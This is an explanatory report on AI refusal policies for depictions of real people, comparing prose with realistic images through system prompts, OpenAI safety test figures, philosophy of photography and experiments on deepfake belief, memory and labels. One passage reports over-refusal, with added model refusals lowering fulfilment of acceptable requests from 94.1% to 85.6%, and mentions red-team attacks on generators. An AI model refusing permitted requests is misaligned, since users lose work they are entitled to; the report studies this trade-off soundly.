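# Should AI refusal policies treat realistic depictions of real people differently from written fiction about them?

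## What is a refusal policy, and what makes a depiction realistic?

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude, the company's text assistant, to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. By contrast, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allowed the image generator in its chatbot, ChatGPT, to depict adult public figures from launch.

Systems like these produce text, images, sound and video on request, and a refusal policy is the set of rules the companies that run them use to decide which requests to decline. Real people are a hard subject for such rules because the person depicted takes no part in the conversation and may never learn of it, and because a history teacher and a blackmailer can type much the same request. The two rules above come from different companies and date from about twenty months apart, so they do not show that anybody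 compared prose with pictures and judged prose more dangerous. Most people would probably consider pictures more dangerous. A picture that looks like a photograph of a senator taking a bribe seems riskier than a short story in which the senator takes one.

### Where a refusal can sit

A company can apply a refusal policy through the model's training, the system prompt, an input or output filter, or the terms of use.

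Training shapes how the model itself responds. OpenAI publishes a description of the behaviour it trains towards, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A model can also be trained to answer a forbidden request with something acceptable instead of refusing. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a later generator, reports a test using prompts the company wrote to provoke every kind of forbidden image. In standard mode, 22.0% of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. In a "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into acceptable pictures, 6.7% of 6,944 images did.

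A system prompt is text that the company places before the user's first message in every conversation. The company can change it by editing the text, whereas changing a trained response takes more training. The instruction about public figures is in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these prompts apply to the Claude website and apps, and updates to them do not apply to the API, which outside developers use to build the model into their own products. Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API and no system prompt, so the same model can operate under different refusal policies in different products.

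A filter is a separate program, often an AI model, that inspects the request or the finished output and can stop either. In OpenAI's 2025 generator, the chat model could decline to call the image tool, a prompt filter could block the call, and an output filter could withhold a finished picture. In the Images 2.0 test, the filters caught 658 of the 685 forbidden images from standard mode and 406 of the 464 from thinking mode. The share of attempts that ended safely was almost equal, at 99.1% and 99.2%, although training had prevented a much larger share of forbidden images in one mode than in the other. An outsider who sees only the final result therefore learns little about which layer produced it.

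Extra layers also block some acceptable requests. When outside testers attacked the 2025 generator, the filters alone avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised this to 97.1% but lowered the share of acceptable requests fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts modelled on everyday use, the same addition changed each figure by only 0.3 of a percentage point, so the additional acceptable requests blocked were mainly ones that resembled attacks.

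Terms of use bind the user. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using another person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A user who breaks the terms can lose access, but by then the picture exists. Terms have the advantage of covering what people do with a picture after it leaves the product. Training and filters mostly cannot do this because, as OpenAI concedes, an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has information about how its output will be used later.

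A refusal prevents a depiction from being made through that product, while a label allows the depiction and tells viewers that it is artificial. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), EU law has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks in AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI describes attaching provenance metadata and an invisible watermark, SynthID, to its pictures. Software can read these marks but viewers can't see them, so a marked image can still reach its audience without a label.

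A takedown happens after somebody has published an image. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it, a covered platform must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid notice. The Act also bans people from knowingly publishing such images. A legal ban applies regardless of what a model can or will produce, though some bans push companies to adopt refusals. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* lists 2 December 2026 as the start date of one such ban, in the EU. The version that negotiators agreed in May covers systems that companies place on the market without reasonable safety measures against non-consensual sexual images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A firm selling a general image generator in Europe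 would find it hard to comply without some kind of refusal.

### Medium, realism, truth and disclosure

People arguing about fakes tend to confuse a depiction's medium, realism, truth and disclosure. The medium can be words, a still or moving image, or a voice. An image, video or voice recording is realistic if an ordinary viewer or listener could take it for a real recording of the person. Truth is whether the person did what the depiction shows. Disclosure is whether the audience learns that the work is invented.

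Medium, realism, disclosure and truth can each change independently. Suppose a comic story and a cartoon both depict a senator pocketing a bribe, and both are plainly made up. They differ only in medium. Replacing the cartoon with a photorealistic picture of the same scene, clearly captioned "AI-generated", changes only the realism. Cropping out the caption changes only the disclosure. If investigators then establish that the senator did take the bribe, exactly as shown, the unchanged picture now shows something true, though it is still not a recording of the event.

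The test of realism applies to the picture without its caption. If the caption counted, adding a label would change both realism and disclosure. Looking like a photograph is not always enough to make a picture realistic. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, mention a video of Winston Churchill and Adolf Hitler singing. The footage may look like film, but few adults would believe the duet happened. Congress adopted a similar standard for intimate images. Under the 2025 Act, a "digital forgery" is one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic depiction.

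Software can detect photorealism fairly well. OpenAI's 2025 system sorted uploaded images by whether they contained a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people, and about a tenth of the images it flagged contained none. The labels don't indicate who the person is, whether they exist, or whether the scene took place.

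Prose has no realism in this sense, because readers do not mistake it for a recording. Even a forged wiretap transcript is only a report of a recording. A fake news report may persuade many readers, but they believe it as an account that somebody has given. Comparing a short story with a photorealistic picture therefore changes both medium and realism, and that comparison alone cannot show which of them matters. Adding a cartoon helps separate the two, because it is an image without realism.

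### Fiction, satire and kinds of deepfake

Fiction is narrative that its author presents as invented. Real person fiction is fiction whose characters are actual, named people. Satire uses exaggeration or invention to criticise or ridicule a person, institution or idea. Parody imitates a recognisable original, such as a speech or a politician's way of talking, for comic or critical effect. A mock campaign advertisement can be both parody and satire. All of these can occur in any medium. Fiction in this sense is open about being invented, whereas deadpan satire sometimes misleads part of its audience.

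A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, mainly face, body and voice. In *Reframing Deepfakes* (*Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts*, 2026), Rothman prefers to keep voice separate because most people understand likeness as visual. Under either definition, a written story uses its subject's name and reputation, and can describe a face without reproducing it.

A public figure is someone whose office or fame makes some of their conduct a matter of public discussion. The category has no clear boundary, so a company that writes a rule about public figures has to decide who counts as one. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for the company's choice at the 2025 launch to let anyone the model could depict opt out of being depicted. Jang did not want staff to decide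 who is "important enough".

From here on, "deepfake" means a realistic depiction, made or altered with AI, of a real person doing or saying something they did not. Matthews and Kidd also require machine learning, and they distinguish deepfakes from shallowfakes, which are videos that have been slowed down, sped up or given doctored sound. Rothman's working definition is broader. It covers anything that appears to be an authentic recording of a person but isn't, whatever technology was used, so an AI re-creation of a bribe that a senator really took would count. Neither definition requires the fake to deceive anyone. Laws differ on that point. Rothman contrasts a Pennsylvania criminal statute, which applies only to fakes likely to deceive a reasonable person, with a California law on intimate images that has no such condition.

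Rothman sorts deepfakes into four kinds by whether the person depicted authorised them and whether they deceive the public into thinking they are authentic.

Unauthorised deepfakes are the familiar kind. The 2023 song "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated the voices of the recording artists Drake and The Weeknd, and people took it for a new release. Authorised deepfakes have the subject's agreement, as when the rapper Eminem danced with a younger digital replica of himself in the video for "Houdini". In a deceptively authorised deepfake, someone can point to a permission, but the person depicted never knowingly approved that use. Rothman's example is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a lawsuit by two voice actors who recorded their voices for what they understood to be research only. They allege that the company then offered clones to its customers. Fictional deepfakes depict people who do not exist, such as the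 AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood. "Fictional" here describes the person, so an invented scene with a real senator falls under one of the other headings.

Rothman presumes that a fake is benign if its subject authorised it and it deceives nobody. An unauthorised fake can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake, though Rothman does not conclude that the law should bar all such fakes, particularly those that offer political commentary and mislead no one. These criteria are hard to apply in a refusal policy because consent and deception depend largely on facts outside the conversation. A model usually cannot verify that the subject agreed, and it cannot foresee whether the user will keep a caption labelling the depiction as fake. It can judge medium and realism from the request and the output, which gives a company a practical reason to write rules about them, whether or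 not they are what makes a depiction wrong.

### Twelve cases

To compare possible rules on equal terms, this report uses two imagined subjects, each depicted in six forms. The first is a senator who takes a bribe, much like the corrupt politician in an example by the philosopher Don Fallis that Matthews and Kidd discuss. The second is a private adult who appears in a sexual scene. Both are invented so that no actual person has to serve as the illustration. In each case, however, the reader should suppose that the person exists, that the event never happened, and that the person has not consented to any of the depictions. If the person did not exist, the pictures would be fictional deepfakes in Rothman's sense, and there would be no subject who could be wronged.

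| Form | Medium | Could it pass for a recording? | Does the audience learn it is invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-style text with a made-up quotation | Words | No | No |
| Story marked as fiction | Words | No | Yes |
| Caricature | Drawn image | No | Yes, from the evident exaggeration |
| Labelled photorealistic image | Still image | Yes | Yes |
| The same image, unlabelled | Still image | Yes | No |
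| Video with a cloned voice, unlabelled | Moving image and voice | Yes | No |

Every version in the table is false, so they don't differ in truth. The story and the caricature differ in medium, the caricature and the labelled image differ in realism, and the two photorealistic images differ in disclosure. A rule that treats the two versions in any of these pairs differently must be based on the property in which they differ.

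Rothman would object that the set sorts fakes by context, separating politics from pornography. In Rothman's view, this kind of sorting has obscured deeper questions about consent and deception. That may well be right for legislation, but companies do sort by context, and the results differ sharply between categories. OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two Images 2.5 models, on prompts designed to break its rules. The safety system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 9.2% of the political ones. Another 90.4% of the political prompts produced a picture that OpenAI's grader rated safe.

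## Does a photorealistic image carry more conviction than prose?

The usual reason for refusing to make the photorealistic picture of the senator while agreeing to write the story is that people believe photographs. That reason conflates two claims. One is that photorealistic images have more evidential force than prose, meaning that they give their audience more reason to believe that what they show happened. The other is that audiences actually believe them more. Either claim could be true without the other, since a viewer may trust a picture that deserves no trust. Philosophers have mostly argued about evidential force, while psychologists have measured belief, attitudes and memories.

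### Why a photograph differs from a description

Suppose a witness wrongly thinks that a senator pocketed an envelope. The witness's description or drawing will include the envelope, but a photograph of the scene will show the senator's hand empty. Descriptions and drawings depend on what their makers believed, whereas a photograph depends on what was in front of the lens, even if the photographer misunderstood the scene. *Digital Fabrication and its Meanings for Photography and Film* sets out the usual defence of this view, which is that a photograph is made by an automatic process, so a different scene would have produced a different photograph. A drawing also varies with the scene, but only through the artist's mind.

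In 1984 the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a person looking at a photograph literally sees the object in it. He held that seeing a thing partly consists of having visual experiences that the thing causes in a purely mechanical way, and that a camera preserves this mechanical link just as a telescope does. He therefore called photographs "transparent", unlike paintings, where the painter's perceptions and choices come between the object and the canvas. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) illustrates the difference with Looty, a dog that belonged to Queen Victoria. On Walton's view, someone who looks at the 1861 oil painting of Looty sees only a representation, but someone who looks at the 1865 photograph sees the dog.

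Few philosophers accept that a photograph lets us literally see a dog that died some 140 years ago, though *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends that claim. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, share the intuition that photographs connect us more firmly to the world than other pictures do, but look for a different explanation. A refusal policy doesn't need the literal claim, because weaker views still treat learning from a photograph as similar to learning by sight. Robert Hopkins, whom Rini discusses, holds that a photograph made by standard methods is roughly as reliable as seeing the thing oneself. Dan Cavedon-Taylor holds that photographs give perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures give only testimonial knowledge, the kind we get from someone's word. We believe a photograph unless we have a reason to doubt it, but another person's word has to meet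 a stricter standard.

Rini describes an 1857 painting, in a Berlin museum, of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily. Rini had been there and thought the painting looked wrong, but could not work out why. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view for the composition, and that nobody could have seen the temple from that angle.

These arguments are about photographs, and image generators don't produce photographs. What a generated picture shows depends on the user's request and the model's training, so it can show the senator with an envelope even if the senator was never near one. Under the causal test, it belongs with the drawing. Its advantage over the drawing is that it looks like a photograph, which would have been good evidence. Crippen, in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, attributes much of the harm of deepfakes to this resemblance, because people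 assume that photographs show things that happened. The arguments therefore establish a difference between real photographs and prose, but they support treating a realistic fake differently from prose only if viewers mistake the fake for a real photograph.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini's own argument is about how fakes affect genuine recordings. Much of what anyone knows comes from other people's word, and Rini argues that audio and video recordings help keep those people honest, a role Rini calls the "epistemic backstop". Sometimes a recording corrects a lie after the fact. For months in 1974 Richard Nixon denied having known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing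 a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he resigned.

Rini thinks the more important effect of recordings is on people who are never caught by one. Anyone who makes a claim about a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it, which gives even a person who doesn't much value honesty a reason to be truthful and careful.

Deepfakes can weaken the role of recordings as a backstop without fooling anybody. If Nixon could plausibly have replied that someone had cloned his voice, people would have argued over the tape instead of accepting it as proof. Rini calls such an episode a "backstop crisis" and expects that, after enough of them, people will treat a recording as testimony, only as reliable as whoever supplies it. There is some sign of this already. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Twitter posts about the war in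 Ukraine, in which the most frequent deepfake-related falsehood was the claim that real footage was a deepfake.

One objection is that testimony has survived Photoshop, even though people have known for decades that photographs can be altered. Rini replies that moving recordings grip people more than stills do, perhaps because they feel more like ordinary experience. A second recording of the same event also used to be strong corroboration for a doubtful one, but a forger can now generate the second with machine learning as well. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports Rini's further reply that when Photoshop made stills unreliable, people could fall back on video and audio, and it is not clear what they could fall back on next.

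This argument sharply separates pictures from prose, because a written story about the senator, however vicious, gives nobody a new reason to doubt recordings. It fits the senator better than the private adult. Rini thinks the backstop may cover only public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home. The damage also comes from the whole supply of convincing fakes, so any single picture contributes very little, and one that keeps its label probably contributes even less.

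### What a video is worth once fakes are cheap

Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), treats the loss as a quantity. His claim is that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers, and he borrows his account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Let S be the senator's taking the bribe, and let V be the appearance of a video that seems to show it. The video supports S only if V is more likely when S is true than when S is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the change:

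odds of S after V = odds of S before V × P(V if S is true) ÷ P(V if S is false)

Invented numbers show how much depends on the last term. Suppose a viewer initially gives the senator a 1% chance of having taken the bribe. Suppose also that a real bribe would produce a video one time in ten, and that while fakes are expensive, an innocent senator would face such a video one time in 10,000. The video is then 1,000 times as likely if the senator is guilty, and the viewer should end up about 91% sure of guilt. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to one in 100, the video is only ten times as likely under guilt, and the viewer should end up about 9% sure. Skyrms measures information in favour of S by the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. On that measure, the same video carries about 6.5 bits when fakes are expensive and about 3.2 when they are cheap.

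A typed report of the bribe never had the high ratio, because anyone could always make one up in a minute. Readers have long been used to this, and they tend to ask who published it. Fallis's account therefore suggests that the value of video as evidence will fall towards that of text as fakes spread. Until viewers adjust, those who still reason as if fakes were rare will be 91% sure on evidence that supports only 9% confidence.

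The same arithmetic can be used to judge labels. Once viewers know that a video is AI-generated, their opinion of the senator should hardly change, because the video is about as likely to exist whether the senator is guilty or innocent, and the likelihood ratio is therefore close to one.

Fakes may also deprive viewers of knowledge even when their beliefs are true. In a well-known philosophical example, a driver happens to look at the one real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver correctly believes it is a barn but could easily have been wrong, so many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is one. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that someone who watches a genuine video among sophisticated fakes would be in much the same position. When the paper appeared, the chance of encountering such a fake was still low, so its argument was a warning about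 the future.

### Phenomenal immediacy

None of this explains why a person who knows the odds might be swayed anyway. The term "phenomenal immediacy", used by the philosophers Story and Jenkins in their work on the ethics of deepfake pornography, may help. The harder a representation is to doubt, the more phenomenal immediacy it has. They use the term in a moral argument about people's control over their own social identity, to explain why deepfakes are especially worrying. Their example of something more immediate than video is the Holodeck in *Star Trek*, a room that surrounds its user with lifelike simulated people.

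The idea suggests that depictions of the senator become more convincing from story to caricature to photorealistic still to video with a cloned voice. A reader of the story has to imagine the scene and can see that someone chose the words. A caricature shows the viewer the scene, but its lines and exaggerations are reminders that someone drew it. A photorealistic still may show no sign that someone made it up. Video with a cloned voice adds movement, timing and sound, each of which a doubter would have to explain away.

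The ranking holds only if everything else is equal. A blurred clip from an anonymous account is easier to doubt than a front-page report in a newspaper the reader has trusted for years. Story and Jenkins also assume that beliefs people pick up from seeing are hard to dislodge. They cite research on how people cling to discredited beliefs, but acknowledge that they found no study testing this for memories formed specifically from visual perception. The ranking is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, and much of the experimental work tests some part of it.

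### The sceptics

Several philosophers think these worries rest on a misunderstanding of how people used photographs before AI. Photographs have been faked almost since the camera was invented. *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) cites the critic Sadakichi Hartmann, who noted in 1904 that nearly every professional photographer used trickery of some kind. The ideal of the untouched photograph came later. In 1920, Arthur Conan Doyle vouched in print for faked photographs of fairies.

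Crippen grants all this but thinks transparency survives as part of what people mean by the word "photograph". In a simple experiment, Crippen showed people two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him, and asked who was in them. People answered "Jesus" without hesitation for the paintings, but mainly tried to name the actors in the stills. They treated a camera image as a record of whoever was in front of the camera, and a painting as a product of imagination. Crippen thinks this convention explains why fakes are harmful now and why the harm may not last. If people stop assuming that photograph-like images show real events, they will be back where they were before photography, when both pictures and written accounts called for suspicion.

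Habgood-Coote and Harris put more weight on where a recording comes from. Habgood-Coote argues that people rarely rely on their eyes alone; they ask who supplied the evidence. Predictions of an "epistemic apocalypse" depend on the assumption that other people are easily fooled. Harris has argued that a video convinces people through its source as well as its content, so a very realistic clip from a dubious source may persuade nobody. But in *Real Fakes* he accepts that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when they leave true beliefs intact, and he tries to work out when this happens.

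Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. They accept that deepfakes may raise the number of false positives, meaning videos of things that never happened. But they find his model of communication too simple and replace it with one that biologists use for animal signals. In that model, a signal can remain worth heeding even though some senders fake it, and the threat from deepfakes might still be negligible. Sorell (2022) disputes both Fallis and Rini in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, and doubts that the technology is well suited to making believable political misinformation.

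The sceptics seem right about journalists, courts and anyone else with time to trace a source. They are also right that deception doesn't require generated images. *Beyond Credibility* notes that fact-checkers often find genuine photographs placed in a false context. The sceptics' case is weaker when someone scrolls past a picture in two seconds, sees no source and doesn't intend to check. It is weaker still when the picture shows a private adult, because no newsroom will investigate it. The argument that fakes won't cause a catastrophe also doesn't settle whether pictures are somewhat more convincing than words. Testing that requires experiments in which some people watch a video and others read the same content.

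### Video against text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with 7,609 Americans. The messages came from 48 political advertisements and 24 widely watched YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see nothing. Viewers and readers rated how strongly they believed that the event in the message had happened (for example, that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college), how much they agreed with the message, and how likely they were to share it.

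The table gives the average advantage of video over transcript. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Intention to share | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Perceived importance of the topic | 0.04 | Not measured |

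Compared with a transcript, video made people noticeably more willing to believe that something had happened, but only slightly more willing to change their minds about the issue. Even the clip with the smallest effect on belief changed belief more than any clip changed attitudes. Reading a transcript shifted attitudes by 0.07 of a standard deviation for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips, compared with seeing nothing. Adding pictures and sound shifted attitudes further by about the same amount.

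These clips were real, however, and transcripts are dull to read. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a well-written article might do better than a transcript, in which case their figures overstate video's advantage.

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger ran an experiment in autumn 2020. They commissioned deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren, made with a professional actor, and put an invented scandal about her into a mock Facebook feed. In a representative sample of 5,724 Americans, some people saw the scandal as a video, some heard it as audio and some read it as text. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of its audience, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio,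 the fake text or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

In a second task, the same people tried to identify the deepfakes among eight news clips. Their success depended heavily on the content. Only 21% spotted a short fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation. People also rejected genuine footage that embarrassed their own side. Only 20% of the Democrats accepted a real leaked clip of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president, compared with half of the Republicans. This result fits Rini's worry about real recordings better than the fear that everyone will fall for fakes.

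Other early comparisons have had mixed results. Ching and colleagues searched for experiments on deepfakes published up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant papers, only six of which compared deepfakes with another format such as text. Two of the six found that people rated the deepfake version as more vivid and credible than text. Two others found no advantage in credibility, and the remaining two found none in memory. All 22 measured outcomes immediately after exposure, and few checked whether the deepfakes were well made.

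A poor fake gives its viewers extra clues. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* reports five experiments in which 2,215 people judged whether political speeches were real. They did significantly better with sound and pictures than with a transcript alone, and found fakes with synthetic voices harder to detect than fakes with voice actors. Richer media may therefore make a scene look more real while also exposing more of a poor fake's flaws. This could explain why genuine clips were more convincing than text in one set of experiments, while the deepfakes of 2020 were only about as convincing as text. If so, a better generator would remove the clues and keep the realism.

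### Memory

A picture might also convince people by leaving a false memory. Long before deepfakes, a well-known experiment used doctored photographs to lead some people to remember a childhood hot-air balloon ride they had never taken. But that study had no group that only read about the ride. Ching and colleagues report that when later researchers added one, photographs were no better at creating false memories than a simple written narrative. The proposed explanation is that readers have to imagine the scene themselves and so process it more deeply.

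Experiments with deepfakes have so far repeated this result. Murphy and Flynn (2021) presented invented events as text, as text with a photograph or as a deepfake, and asked people whether they remembered them. The deepfakes created false memories, but not at a significantly different rate from the other formats. In 2023 Murphy and colleagues showed 436 people clips of film remakes that do not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. On average, 49% came to remember a fake remake, and short written descriptions were just as effective. According to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Murphy said the findings did not suggest a "uniquely powerful threat", but acknowledged that deepfakes might do more damage if they went viral or stayed in the mind for longer.

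In 2024, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether AI-altered images and videos produce false memories. Their 200 participants first saw a set of original images. After an unrelated task, they saw either the same images again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. People in the last group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals twice, and were more confident in them. That is a large effect for altered pictures compared with unaltered ones, but the study doesn't show how pictures compare with prose, because nobody in it read a misleading description.

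### Newer generators

Most of these fakes were crude by the standards of 2026. Making the 2020 deepfakes took industry partners and an actor, and several early experiments used satirical clips that participants might already have seen. Newer still images seem to contain few clues that they are fake. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that in recent studies people distinguished real from generated images only slightly better than chance.

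The most useful recent comparison with text is *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, from University College Cork. The researchers asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. They then showed 443 people invented stories about Irish politicians, including deputy prime minister Simon Harris, as text, synthetic audio or video. The videos planted false memories. Although deepfakes have become far easier to make, the student's videos had no clear advantage over the typed stories (PsyPost, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*).

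In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky compared a deepfake with a real video that had the same script, which most of the early studies lacked. They did not include a text group. Each 60-second video showed a fictional official, John Carter, admitting in a bar to having taken a bribe. The real video was footage of an actor, and in the deepfake they had swapped in a different actor's face. Viewers rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Without any warning, the average was 2.18 for the real video and 2.14 for the deepfake, so the fake was, for practical purposes, as convincing as the original.

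### Do labels remove the effect?

Clark and Lewandowsky designed their experiments mainly to test warnings. In the second, with 275 Americans, a control group watched the real film with slot-machine noise covering the confession and gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Viewers who watched the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, while those told beforehand that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" averaged 0.62. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, whereas Fallis's account implies that it should have removed nearly all of it. People who said they believed the warning still relied on what they had watched.

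A more general warning, which only reminded people that deepfakes exist, lowered the rating to 0.73, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of the specific warning. But the general warning also reduced belief in the genuine film, from 2.18 to 1.49. General warnings thus cause some of the harm that Rini predicted.

A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video made entirely by generative AI, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Viewers who had been warned still leaned towards believing that someone had seen her eat a burger, with an average of 1.04.

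Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their findings are complicated by John Carter being fictional. Participants had to judge his guilt within a story, and some may have thought they were supposed to accept the confession as part of it. A warning might work better if the person were real, such as a senator.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated woman on a podcast name a local politician as the driver, and half of those viewers first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content likely to be false. Viewers who saw the warning rated the politician less guilty than other viewers did, but still significantly more guilty than people who had only read the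 briefing did. The warning affected opinions of the video more than opinions of the politician, accounting for about 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake and about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings.

These results do not show that pictures have a special power to persuade. The podcast video showed a woman making an accusation, not the accident itself, and the bribery film showed a man talking. Both are testimony on camera, and a written accusation with the same warning might have had the same lingering effect. Spearing and colleagues connect their result with the "continued influence effect", a long-established finding that misinformation keeps affecting people's reasoning after they receive a clear and credible correction. Much of the research on this effect used text.

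Labels on text do not always have much effect either. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label, but the messages remained just as persuasive. An argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it, so ignoring an authorship label may be reasonable, but it is harder to defend ignoring a label on a picture that appears to show a crime. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

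A deepfake may damage someone's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. Hameleers and colleagues tracked voters' reactions to deepfakes of politicians over time. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, the videos reduced support for the politicians even among viewers who realised the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully undo the damage.

### The size of the gap

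Video convinces people that an event took place more than text does, by a best estimate of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. For attitudes and sharing, the figure would be 52 or 53. Nobody has shown that pictures reliably produce more false memories than words do.

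The belief estimate comes from genuine footage, and the 2020 deepfakes showed no advantage over text. The effect of current fakes is probably closer to the higher figure, because viewers found the face-swapped official as convincing as the real actor. Growing suspicion of all video works to reduce that effect, and no experiment has yet properly compared output from the best 2026 generators with text in a large sample.

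These numbers also come from a narrower comparison than the one relevant to refusal policy. The text in the experiments was a transcript or a news story, presented to participants as real. No experiment compared a photorealistic image with a story marked as fiction. An unlabelled picture of the senator would surely produce far more false belief than such a story, but mostly because readers are told that the story is invented. The fairer comparison is between the unlabelled picture and news-style text with a made-up quotation, where the measured advantage of the realistic version is small.

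Two of the report's cases are almost untested. The first is a still image of someone doing something, such as taking an envelope. The experiments mostly showed people talking, so they provide little evidence about such images. The second is a sexual scene depicting a private adult. The experiments used politicians, film stars and invented characters, and none included a scene of this kind. Whether viewers believe such a scene may not be what matters most to the person depicted.

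## Can a realistic image wrong its subject when nobody is deceived?

Carl Öhman's *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020) describes a case in which one person, B, makes a pornographic deepfake of another, A, from ordinary pictures that A posted online. The technology guarantees that A will never find out, that B cannot share the video, and that nobody else can learn it exists. Öhman expected most people to feel that B still does something wrong, and Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, expects the same.

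The set-up rules out blackmail, lost work, humiliation and false belief, which are the usual reasons for objecting to a deepfake. It also makes the deepfake closely resemble a private sexual fantasy, which likewise puts a real person into a sexual scene without asking, draws on their appearance, and stays with the person who has it. Few people think that having such a fantasy wrongs anybody. Öhman's dilemma is that it seems hard to condemn B's deepfake while excusing the fantasy.

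One difference is that the deepfake exists outside B's head, but so does a sexual story about A that B types and locks in a drawer. An objection to the unseen deepfake therefore supports a stricter refusal policy for images than for prose only if it doesn't apply equally to the story.

### Gender and domination

Öhman's own solution is to stop treating A and B as two isolated individuals. The deepfake and the fantasy are hard to tell apart when considered in isolation, but as one instance of a widespread practice, the deepfake belongs to a system that degrades women, and Öhman locates the wrong there. The practice mostly targets women. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and 99% of those put women's faces on performers' bodies. Mahr's *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation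 of gendered power* (2026) adds the example of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes from ordinary photographs. It could not realistically undress a man because its makers had trained it only on women's bodies.

On this view, a sexual deepfake of a famous actress is worse than one of a male politician, even though both people would rather the deepfakes of them did not exist. Kirkpatrick accepts that gender oppression explains why many deepfakes are so serious, but he doubts that it explains the basic wrong. He suspects most people would say that a sexual deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual Western man wrongs him too.

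Öhman's argument doesn't depend on the medium either. Written pornography can also present women as objects for men's use. If men used text generators to write sexual stories about women they know, on the scale of today's deepfakes, the same reasoning would count against the stories. The only reason the argument supports a stricter rule for images is that most of the abuse so far has involved them.

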